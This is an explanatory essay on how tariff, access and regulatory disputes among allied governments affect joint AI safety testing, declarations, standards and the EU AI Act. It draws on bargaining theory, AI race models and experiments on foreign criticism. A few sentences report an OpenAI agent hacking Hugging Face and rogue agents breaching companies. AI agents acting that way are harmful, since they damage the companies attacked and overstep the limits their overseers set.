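# How international disputes affect AI safety coordination between allied governments

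## The governments, the disputes and what coordination means

Safety coordination between allied governments is joint action to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It ranges from modest steps, such as several government laboratories running the same test on the same model, to a law that lets officials in Brussels keep a model off the market in 27 countries. Allied governments here are those that share a defence treaty or a long-standing security partnership, chiefly the United States, the EU states, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The EU itself is included because it makes AI law for its members. These governments began creating shared bodies and texts for AI safety in 2023. They have also quarrelled, more sharply since early 2025, over how to regulate AI, over who may buy chips or test new models, and over trade and territory.

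Do these disputes make allied governments less willing to constrain AI development together? A constraint here is any rule or commitment that makes a developer test, delay, restrict or stop a model. And when one government publicly criticises another's AI policy, with or without a threat, does the criticism help or harm the people in the criticised country who want safety rules? Voters who resent foreign pressure may rally behind the law that the foreign government dislikes, a reaction political scientists call backlash. A country could then end up with firmer rules at home but fewer joint rules with its allies.

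### Where the frontier developers are

Most frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, come from one ally, the United States. Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, report that the United States produced about forty large foundation models (general-purpose models that other products are built on) in 2025, compared with fifteen in China and three in the EU. They also cite an estimate that three American cloud companies power about 70 percent of Europe's digital services. The model counts probably understate the American lead at the frontier, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. France, Canada and South Korea have their own developers, which are some way behind.

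The allied governments have different ways to influence AI developers. The United States can influence the leading developers directly, through its own law or by asking. The other governments can set conditions for their own markets or rely on the developers' goodwill. China is not one of the allies, but it affects their coordination because American strategy treats AI largely as a race between the two countries. The AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, found that two recent Chinese open models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

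### Four levels of coordination

The lightest level of coordination is technical exchange, in which government specialists share methods, tools and results. Most of it runs through AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's institute, founded in November 2023, examines frontier models before their release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities that way (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its American counterpart, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. The EU's AI Office differs from both because it enforces the law as well as taking part in joint tests.

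Ten such bodies belong to an international network that began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2025 the network published its third joint test, on AI agents, meaning programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the members divided the work:

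- Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Other members translated the tasks and checked the results by hand.
- Britain led on cybersecurity. Britain, Australia and the EU ran two standard sets of hacking problems with identical settings, then varied the settings to see what changed.

In the fraud and leakage tests, the agents passed only about 60 to 70 percent of tasks even in the best combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99 percent in an earlier exercise on plain conversation. The participants warned that the samples were small and considered the lessons about method the main result. The models appear in the results only as "Model A", "Model B" and so on, so no developer faced any consequence. The United States, a founder of the network, is not on the published list of participants.

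Political declarations publicly commit governments to a shared view of the problem. They usually have no legal force, so a government risks little by signing one or by ignoring it later. The standard example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Its signatories agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among them. The summit also led to a recurring scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. That edition makes no policy recommendations, which is partly why so many governments can support the assessment.

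Common standards go further because they set out how to do something, such as test a model. If two institutes test the same model with different settings, neither government can safely rely on the other's result. In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, finished its first shared guidance, which is addressed to independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics covered: how to define a test's purpose, how to keep settings and scoring comparable, how to draw out a model's best performance so that the test does not understate its abilities, and what records to keep.

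The guidance is still some way short of a formal standard. The British institute wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that best practice of this kind could later inform formal standards, and that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. National interest is present even here. The network's document builds on an American one, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American aims in the network as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISI's parent.)

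Binding limits are rules that a government can enforce against a developer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the working example. Most of it sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some practices, such as social scoring. A separate part covers providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, every such provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

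Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in the law means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with equivalent impact. The law presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that the Commission has put under review. The provider must then:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will;
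- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties apply when a model is placed on the EU market, wherever its provider is based. The law mostly doesn't cover research and testing before that point, but frontier developers must also assess the systemic risks that arise from development itself. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance.

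The duties took effect in August 2025, while the EU put off its separate rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

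The AI Act is coordination in the full sense among the EU's 27 member states, since they share one set of rules. It also binds American companies without the American government's agreement, and much of the transatlantic dispute arises from this unilateral effect.

### Three kinds of dispute

One way to sort the disputes is by what would end them. A dispute over AI rules ends when somebody changes an AI policy. A dispute over access ends when somebody hands over a model or licenses a chip. Disputes about tariffs or territory end with a concession unrelated to AI, but they can do considerable damage to AI policy in the meantime.

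The dispute over rules began before the second Trump administration. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, written before the AI Act was final, found that the two systems agreed on broad principles but had more differences than similarities in their details. Chhangani and Kumar attribute the divide to regulatory culture: the EU writes binding rules, while American administrations of both parties have preferred voluntary frameworks. The tone changed in 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit that February, and that a month later NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills they expected of members.

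Yet the United States stayed in the network of institutes, hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025, and supplied much of the groundwork for its guidance. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name but continued its work. This shows why it is useful to consider the four levels separately. A government can fight over binding limits and still cooperate on measurement, and a single measure of "coordination" would hide that difference.

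Disputes over access directly affect technical exchange. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute tested them. By 11 October, the administration had dropped its request that developers hold models back, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times. The request alone put the testing in doubt because the British institute has no legal right to the models. Disputes over chips raise the same problem at an earlier stage, since models depend on them. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips to many European countries, and the Trump administration later repealed it.

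Tariff and territorial disputes, such as the Greenland crisis, affect AI policy less directly. One way is through issue linkage, in which a government makes agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another, such as lower tariffs in return for lighter enforcement of a digital law. Another is through distrust. A government that doubts an ally's word on trade may also doubt its promise to share a model or a warning, and may pursue digital sovereignty, which means depending less on foreign companies and governments for technology. Real cases often involve both AI and trade. The EU's commitment to buy $40 billion of American chips, which Chhangani and Kumar describe, concerns AI hardware but is part of a trade agreement.

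### Why before-and-after comparison fails

The obvious method, comparing a government's AI policy before and after a dispute, can't separate the dispute's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Those other changes have been large since 2024. The American presidency changed hands, companies lobbied in every capital, and the models improved. Bengio and colleagues report that in one year the coding tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. Any of these developments could move a government towards or away from constraining AI without any influence from an ally.

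In the summer of 2026, the timing of government decisions was a poor guide to their causes. The EU's enforcement powers began days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the 2024 law had already set the date. In the same weeks, the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. Those incidents may well have mattered, though the order of events alone cannot establish it. The EU's decision to delay part of the AI Act is even harder to explain. American officials had pressed for looser rules, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the change was presented as a matter of simplification and Europe's competitiveness. Those goals had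 many European backers.

Causation can also run from the policy to the dispute. Governments choose whom to threaten, and they have reason to target a policy that is already at risk of being dropped. If it is then dropped, the threat looks more effective than it was. A government may also criticise an ally because the ally has begun to enforce its rules. Criticism and strict enforcement then appear together, even though the criticism did not cause the enforcement.

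Several kinds of evidence avoid parts of this problem. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants read about foreign criticism. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, including in how elections and new AI models affect them, so researchers can attribute a gap in their answers to the text. But reading a paragraph in a questionnaire is very different from seeing months of headlines, and the experiment measures voters' opinions rather than government decisions.

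Statistical studies of real events try to estimate what would have happened without a threat by looking at other countries. In an invented example, support for AI rules rises from 50 to 58 percent in a country that an ally has threatened, and from 50 to 55 percent in a similar country that nobody threatened. Comparing support before and after the threat puts its effect at eight percentage points. Subtracting the other country's five-point rise gives a better estimate of three points, provided that support would otherwise have changed equally in both countries. That condition is hard to meet for AI because the United States has pressed many of its allies at once, leaving few unaffected countries for comparison.

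Ordinary opinion surveys cannot isolate a cause, but they show how much support for safety rules there was to gain or lose. Theories of bargaining and alliances predict which disputes should do damage, and at which level of coordination. The main tool for studying single decisions is process tracing, in which a researcher tests rival explanations against timing, documents and participants' accounts. If drafts show that officials had settled on a delay before a threat arrived, the threat did not cause it. The case that the threat mattered is much stronger if the text changed the week after and the minutes mention the threat. This method works best on short episodes, because fewer other things have time to change. The quarrel over British testing went from first reports to reversal in under three weeks, whereas the argument over the AI Act has run for years.

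## What theories of bargaining, alliances and races predict

An ally's threat could lead a country to loosen its AI rules, tighten them, or leave them unchanged. A respectable theory predicts each outcome, so a researcher who chooses a theory after seeing the outcome can explain any result. The theories become useful when researchers work out what each one predicts before they know the outcome.

### Bargaining at two tables

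At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments did almost all of this, although each policy had faced strong opposition at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam built a theory of negotiation on this episode in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). In each country he found a faction that already wanted what foreigners were demanding but was too weak to win alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it. American negotiators sometimes asked their counterparts to press them harder on oil imports.

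Putnam describes each leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, agencies, companies and voters whose consent the leader needs. He calls this consent ratification, whether it is a Senate vote or an industry's willingness to cooperate. A government's win-set is all the international agreements it could get ratified. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap. Leaders who misjudge what they can get ratified may break promises they meant to keep.

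The size of a win-set depends heavily on what happens without a deal. People who would lose little if talks failed have little reason to accept a compromise they dislike. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. His reasoning also applies to AI, since the United States can regulate the leading developers without any ally's permission.

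Suppose two allies are negotiating a joint rule for frontier developers, whose strictness can range from 0 (no requirements) to 10 (a ban on training more capable models). Ally A then threatens ally B with tariffs unless B accepts a looser rule.

| What happens | A can ratify | B can ratify | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2 to 6 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
| B gives way | 2 to 6 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 6 |
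| Mild backlash in B | 2 to 6 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 6 |
| Strong backlash in B | 2 to 6 | 7 to 9 | None |
| A's campaign hardens A's own voters | 2 to 3 | 4 to 9 | None |

The threat can widen B's win-set because it makes failing to agree more harmful to B. Exporters who never cared about AI press their government to settle, and B can then ratify any deal from 2 upwards, including looser ones it would have rejected before. But the threat can also make any concession look like surrender. If B's voters then insist on at least 7, no deal is acceptable to both countries.

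If a mild backlash raises B's minimum only to 5, the possible deals run from 5 to 6, and A's threat has made the joint rule stricter. A negotiator who plainly cannot make further concessions often gets a better deal, as long as the other side can still meet the demand. Putnam took this logic from the economist Thomas Schelling.

The last row concerns the country that makes the threat. Leaders like to rally their public before a negotiation, and Putnam warned that this may change attitudes irreversibly and block a later compromise. A's government could win a concession from B but find that its own voters now reject any joint rule B would sign.

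When talks fail, each ally falls back on its national rules, so B might enforce a strictness of 7 while A stays at 2. Real negotiations cover testing, secrecy, liability and other issues at once, so a single scale leaves out many possible compromises.

### When foreign pressure helps and when it backfires

Putnam used the word "reverberation" for foreign pressure that shifts the balance of domestic politics. He thought it might work in the foreigners' favour because offending a partner can cause trouble later, and because a message from abroad can change minds or encourage a minority when a question is uncertain. One German who was won over to the 1978 stimulus pointed out that even the cautious central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements had come to support it. Putnam expected such persuasion mostly between countries with close relations, and more often in economic than in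 military matters.

Pressure can also cause a backlash. Putnam thought this was the less common result, because governments would avoid public pressure if they expected it to backfire. He also thought a backlash was more likely when people see the critic as an adversary. The political scientist Rochelle Terman has since developed this point into a theory of criticism between friends and rivals.

These expectations may be too optimistic for AI. Putnam's theory assumes that governments want an agreement and choose their words to help reach it. But a politician who attacks an ally's law to please voters or companies at home gains from the attack even if the law survives, so they have little reason to stop when it backfires. It is also unclear who counts as an adversary. After months of tariffs and territorial claims, a country's voters can stop regarding the US government as a friend even though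 the United States remains their treaty ally.

The Bonn case supports a firmer prediction that outside pressure should change policy only where an organised domestic group already wants the change. In Europe, that group could be companies that want lighter AI rules, and in the United States it would be supporters of safety legislation. Criticism from Brussels or London could give the American supporters what one German advocate of the stimulus called a useful "tailwind", or it could let their opponents portray them as agents of foreign regulators.

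### Linked issues and chokepoints

Issue linkage can defeat a rule without changing anybody's opinion of it. Suppose that 55 of 100 legislators support a strict AI law, and that ten of them represent districts that export cars. Those ten would give up the law in return for lower foreign tariffs. Nobody in their own country can offer that trade, but a negotiator can if a foreign government agrees to cut its tariffs once the law is repealed. Support for the law then falls to 45. Putnam called this synergistic linkage, because the international deal creates an option that domestic politics could not supply. Surveys could therefore show steady public support for AI rules even as legislatures repealed them.

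Linkage can also lead governments to accept constraints. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier developers. Governments that want chips for economic reasons would then accept safety rules they might not otherwise adopt. The plan depends on the main chip-exporting governments wanting strict rules. A government with other priorities could instead make chip exports conditional on looser regulation.

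*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why some governments can impose such conditions and others can't. Global networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks about international payments. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. In AI, the hubs include American chips, cloud services and frontier models.

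When one country uses another's dependence to coerce it, it gives the dependent country a reason to become less dependent. Suppose a country could build its own computing capacity for €100 billion and would lose €400 billion if a foreign supplier cut it off. On expected cost alone, building makes sense once the chance of a cut-off exceeds one in four. A threat can raise the country's estimate of that chance above one in four even if nobody carries it out. But construction takes years, and the country may well comply in the meantime because it is still exposed. The argument therefore allows for compliance soon after a threat and reduced dependence later, so almost any behaviour will fit it unless researchers fix the time period in advance.

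Leaving would have mixed effects on safety, because a Europe with its own frontier developer could regulate more freely but would also add a competitor to the race.

### A formal model of an AI race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. The model works as follows:

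- State 1 starts with a research capability x₁ and chooses a level of safety s₁ between 0 and 1. State 2 does the same.
- Safety costs speed. State 1's performance in the race is k₁ = x₁ − s₁.
- State 1 wins with probability P₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)). The number m measures decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at a very high m the slightest lead settles it.
- The winner uses the technology. It works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level; otherwise a disaster strikes both states.
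- A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The number η (eta) stands for enmity and runs from just above 0 to 1.

State 1 therefore chooses its safety level to maximise s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂. A higher safety level makes winning more valuable to State 1 but less likely.

Under these payoffs, two equally capable states that know each other's strength each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. With a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 0.8, both choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 0.4, both choose full safety. A quarrel between allies could therefore reduce safety even if it had nothing to do with AI, because it could make each of them mind more if the other wins the race.

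In this model, when one state adds safety, the other usually does too, but by a smaller amount. The added safety slows the first state, which gives its rival more room to be careful, and it makes losing to the first state less dangerous. If state 2 adds a little safety, state 1's best reply is to add 1 − η(1 − P₁) times as much, provided that neither is already at the maximum. If the states are evenly matched and one adds 0.10, the other adds 0.06 when enmity (η) is 0.8 and 0.09 when it is 0.2.

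The effect can reverse when restraint reduces a leader's underlying capability. In the extreme case where the best performer always wins, a leader whose capability exceeds its rival's by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to 1, where η is the enmity between them. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses full safety. If a rule cuts its research capacity so that the lead shrinks to 0.4, the leader's safety falls to 0.5 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.1. A duty to test models more thoroughly could therefore have quite different effects from a rule that drives researchers abroad. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which the laggard does not use the risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak.

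Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's experiments, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then relies partly on the other's care, and the race becomes more dangerous. This kind of race seems closer to AI development, where several developers test powerful systems at once.

The same problem arises between companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs during the period in which AI systems go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A common rule on research would stretch this period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast outcomes. The comparison between policies is more informative. When one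 lab slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound them all. Adding labs generally makes each one race harder.

Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits. Because the accord sets no limit on speed, each lab in the model gains as much as before from going faster. Shared testing between governments would not change that incentive.

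### The case for competing first

Supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) think coming second is more dangerous than moving too fast. AGI means AI that at least matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the case for racing and identifies four assumptions behind it: developers can build AGI soon; whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who controls it first; and some rival is racing or will race.

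Supporters can add that slowing down might not make AI much safer. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may need them as research assistants. A small lead could also grow quickly once AI systems speed up AI research. If an authoritarian state might use the technology to secure lasting world domination, accepting some risk of an accident could be the lesser evil.

The critics model the strategic problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference and diplomacy can achieve little beyond enforceable limits.

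This result depends on the payoff from racing while the other state holds back. Suppose that payoff is only 2.5, because the winner might lose control of what it has built. Each state then does best by doing what the other does. A state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. A dispute that lowered this estimate from 85 to 75 percent could start a race that neither side wanted. Those who favor racing and their critics therefore disagree partly about whether trust matters at all, and their answers depend on how likely they think the winner is to keep control.

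The critics also dispute the fourth assumption. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and fear that an American rush to get there first would provoke it to do so. A supporter of racing can answer that intentions are hard to verify and that the consequences of guessing wrong could be irreversible. This is a serious reply, but it is at least as good a reason to inspect as to race.

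### The regulation sacrifice

Governments often oppose AI rules by arguing that they need to develop the technology quickly. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Each government that gives up oversight gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and all of them end up less safe. American officials have also used this argument with allies, pressing them to deregulate as part of a shared contest with China.

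Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security should decide the matter, but disputes three assumptions. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation. Abiri compares them to environmental regulations, which reviews have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. The third is that a faster country is a safer one. Abiri replies that weaker oversight also helps hackers and makers of biological weapons, and makes it more likely that someone will lose control of a powerful system.

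The third objection is the strongest, because a government can't keep a loss of control or an engineered epidemic inside a rival's borders. The first is weaker. Scores on a test can converge because the test has become too easy, and a leader that stays a few months ahead year after year still has some lead. Whether those months matter depends on how fast AI can speed up its own development, and so does the case for racing. The comparison with environmental rules is also loose, because few of those rules required companies to delay their best product, as a serious constraint on frontier models might.

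### The Brussels effect

Rules can spread abroad without an international agreement. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules on privacy, chemicals and food safety in other markets as well. She set out five conditions for it. The market must be large, the regulators capable and the rules strict. The rules must apply to something that companies cannot easily move out of the EU's reach, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must also find it easier to follow one standard worldwide than a separate one for Europe. Other countries may later adopt similar laws, when companies that already comply ask their own governments to hold competitors to the same standard.

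Parts of the AI Act fit this theory well. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries. It can't secure the model against theft in Europe alone, and a risk assessment written for EU regulators describes the same model that Americans use, so companies have little reason to do this work twice.

Other parts fit badly. A developer can switch off a feature by location, release a model later in Europe, or keep its strongest system for internal use. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, while in Gan's model the danger comes from the share of computing power that a lab devotes to research, regardless of what it sells. The Commission's small evaluation unit may also not meet Bradford's condition that regulators be capable. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules proved too burdensome. Such warnings are easy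 to make, but they are more believable from a company whose product Europeans cannot easily replace.

Bradford's mechanism also depends on companies' choices, whereas the American government can respond to an EU rule with tariffs. Tariffs would not change the cost of making a separate European version, but they could change how strictly the EU enforces the rule. Requirements for documentation, testing and security should therefore spread more easily than limits on what a model may do or when it may launch.

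### If only two countries host the leading developers

If the United States and China host all the leading developers, an agreement between Washington and its allies might seem unnecessary, because American law could bind every leading lab outside China and no allied treaty could bind a Chinese one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires verification between them. On this view, the decisive agreement is the one between Washington and Beijing.

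Such an agreement would still need equipment and components that the allies control. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. Belfield notes that many steps in this supply chain have one to three companies, while each controlled item used in nuclear technology has between six and 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes monitoring practical, but it also gives a few allied governments the power to withhold help.

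An ally that stayed out of an agreement in anger could also become a refuge for untracked hardware and for researchers. Enough of this hardware in countries outside the agreement could support a large secret training run, and researchers could move to wherever inspectors have no access. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of a few chips can then run it.

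Judging by past military technologies, allied governments have better prospects of jointly keeping dangerous AI models from those who would misuse them than of jointly slowing their own developers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Non-proliferation, in which states keep a dangerous technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use, is the multilateral approach with a strong precedent.

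Allied agreement is therefore not enough to stop a race with China, but it still matters, mostly for enforcement. It could also matter in American politics, but only if the president already wanted limits and used allied demands to argue for them at home, as Schmidt used the Bonn summit.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

The theories disagree about what follows a threat, who reacts to it and how long the reaction lasts. The table lists each prediction and the observations that would count against it.

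| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion widens the win-set | Within about a year of a serious threat, the threatened ally weakens or delays an AI rule, and officials' records connect the two | Officials had settled the change before the threat, or similar allies that faced no threat weakened their rules just as much |
| Backlash narrows the win-set | People who learn of the threat support the rule more, and legislators then demand stricter terms | Support stays flat or falls, or it rises while legislators accept the same terms as before |
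| Pressure needs domestic partners | Policy moves only where an organised group already wanted the change | Governments give way although no such group exists |
| Coercion drives the dependent side away | Over about five years, threatened countries cut their reliance on American chips, cloud services and models more than other countries do | Their reliance grows at the same rate as elsewhere |
| Regulation sacrifice | Governments loosen constraints when a rival catches up or deregulates | Constraints hold or tighten after a rival's advance |
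| Brussels effect | Developers apply the EU's testing and security duties worldwide | Developers keep separate European practices, or withhold models from Europe |

Some of these predictions can be true at the same time. Voters may rally behind a law while exporters persuade the government to trade it away, so a survey showing backlash would not prove that coercion had failed. The regulation sacrifice and the theories of allied pressure conflict more directly. If competition with China drives AI policy, allied governments are likely to loosen their rules when Chinese models improve, whether or not Washington has threatened them. If pressure from Washington drives it, the threatened governments are likely to loosen their rules first and most.

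Putnam's theory also implies that disputes should damage the four levels of coordination in a particular order. Technical exchange, such as joint testing, needs the consent of few people outside the agencies involved, while a binding limit needs the consent of legislators, companies and often voters. A tariff dispute should therefore damage binding limits first and joint testing last. If testing stopped while negotiations over shared laws continued undisturbed, the theory would be wrong about AI, unless the dispute was over access to the models.

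## Experiments and statistics on criticism from abroad

Political scientists use "naming and shaming", or simply "shaming", to mean public condemnation of a country by outsiders. Experiments on shaming deal mostly with climate policy and human rights. In some, the country's citizens turned against the criticised policy, and in others they rallied round their government. However, the researchers did not always measure the same thing. Someone who reads that foreigners condemn a national policy may come to both dislike the policy and resent the foreigners. They may also lose sympathy for campaigners at home who agree with the foreigners, which is an important risk for anyone campaigning for AI rules.

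### A half-kept climate promise

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own emissions target, with no penalty for missing it. Like the political declarations on AI, it relies on social pressure. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) tested whether that pressure could sway American voters.

In the first of their four experiments, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States joins the agreement and pledges to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Participants read one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the government passed no new laws, passed laws that cut emissions by 5 percent, or passed laws that cut them by the full 25 percent. Half of the participants also read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself" for doing nothing or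 so little. All participants then said whether they approved of what the government had done overall.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference to approval only when the government had done something but less than it promised. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people with mixed views of a policy are easier to sway than people who have made up their minds. Criticism also couldn't lower approval of inaction much, because hardly anyone approved of it to begin with.

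Foreign criticism changed how much approval a government could gain by keeping its word. Without criticism, moving from a 5 percent cut to the full 25 percent cut raised approval from 64 to 73 percent, a gain of 9 points. If foreigners criticise only the 5 percent cut, approval for it is 42 percent, so full compliance raises approval by about 30 points. Critics who complain whatever the government does give it slightly less reason to comply.

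Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. When foreigners criticised a government that had kept its promise, approval fell by 9 points among Democrats and rose by 5 among Republicans, though the Republican rise was too small to establish a backlash. Even so, criticism aimed only at the broken promise increased the approval a government gained among Republicans by complying fully, from 7 points to 22.

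In two further experiments in October 2018, the government responded to the criticism. In one, 1,160 participants were told that it had said the other countries were right, apologised and promised to do more. It then lost only 8 points instead of 22. In the other, 1,214 participants were told that it had said foreigners had no right to meddle and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States. It still lost 16 points. Defiance helped the government among Republicans and Independents but made matters worse among Democrats. Apologising is easy, and Tingley and Tomz leave open how long voters would accept an apology if the government did nothing further.

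The fourth experiment, in January 2021, tested whether the source of the criticism mattered. All 2,878 participants read about the 5 percent cut, and the researchers varied whether the criticism came from American allies, other countries, both, or unspecified "many countries". Approval fell by between 13 and 19 points in every case, with no systematic difference between allies and the other critics.

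These effects are large, but they apply to people who have just read the criticism. If a quarter of voters heard about it and reacted the same way, approval across the electorate would fall by five or six points. The participants were also judging a policy in an imagined future, and a real politician's popularity depends on many other things.

### Experiments that found a backlash

In an experiment Rochelle Terman describes in the University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, one group of Americans read about a human rights organisation criticising other countries' criminal justice systems. A second group read the same text with the United States as the target. The second group was less supportive of the campaign, less willing to donate to such an organisation and less supportive of human rights in general. Its members also became more nationalistic and rated their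 country's record more highly. Terman reported the experiment in her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. Keen (2025), a review of the book, quotes her conclusion that criticism made citizens "less willing to mobilize for human rights norms".

Terman's results are compatible with those of Tingley and Tomz. Her participants read about an organisation rather than foreign governments, and about a country's general record rather than a specific promise it had failed to keep. She also asked about campaigners and national pride, while Tingley and Tomz asked about a government's decision. Americans may well disapprove of a half-kept promise and still resent outsiders for pointing it out.

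*Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) reviews experiments that found backlash in other countries, from China to Israel, in which people who read foreign criticism became more supportive of their government or its disputed policies. The review includes Greenhill and Reiter's 2022 experiment on the Convention Against Torture. Abramson, Menon and Gitlin found that foreign criticism made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights. Gruffydd-Jones adds that backlash has generally appeared where governments had already presented foreign pressure as an attack on the nation.

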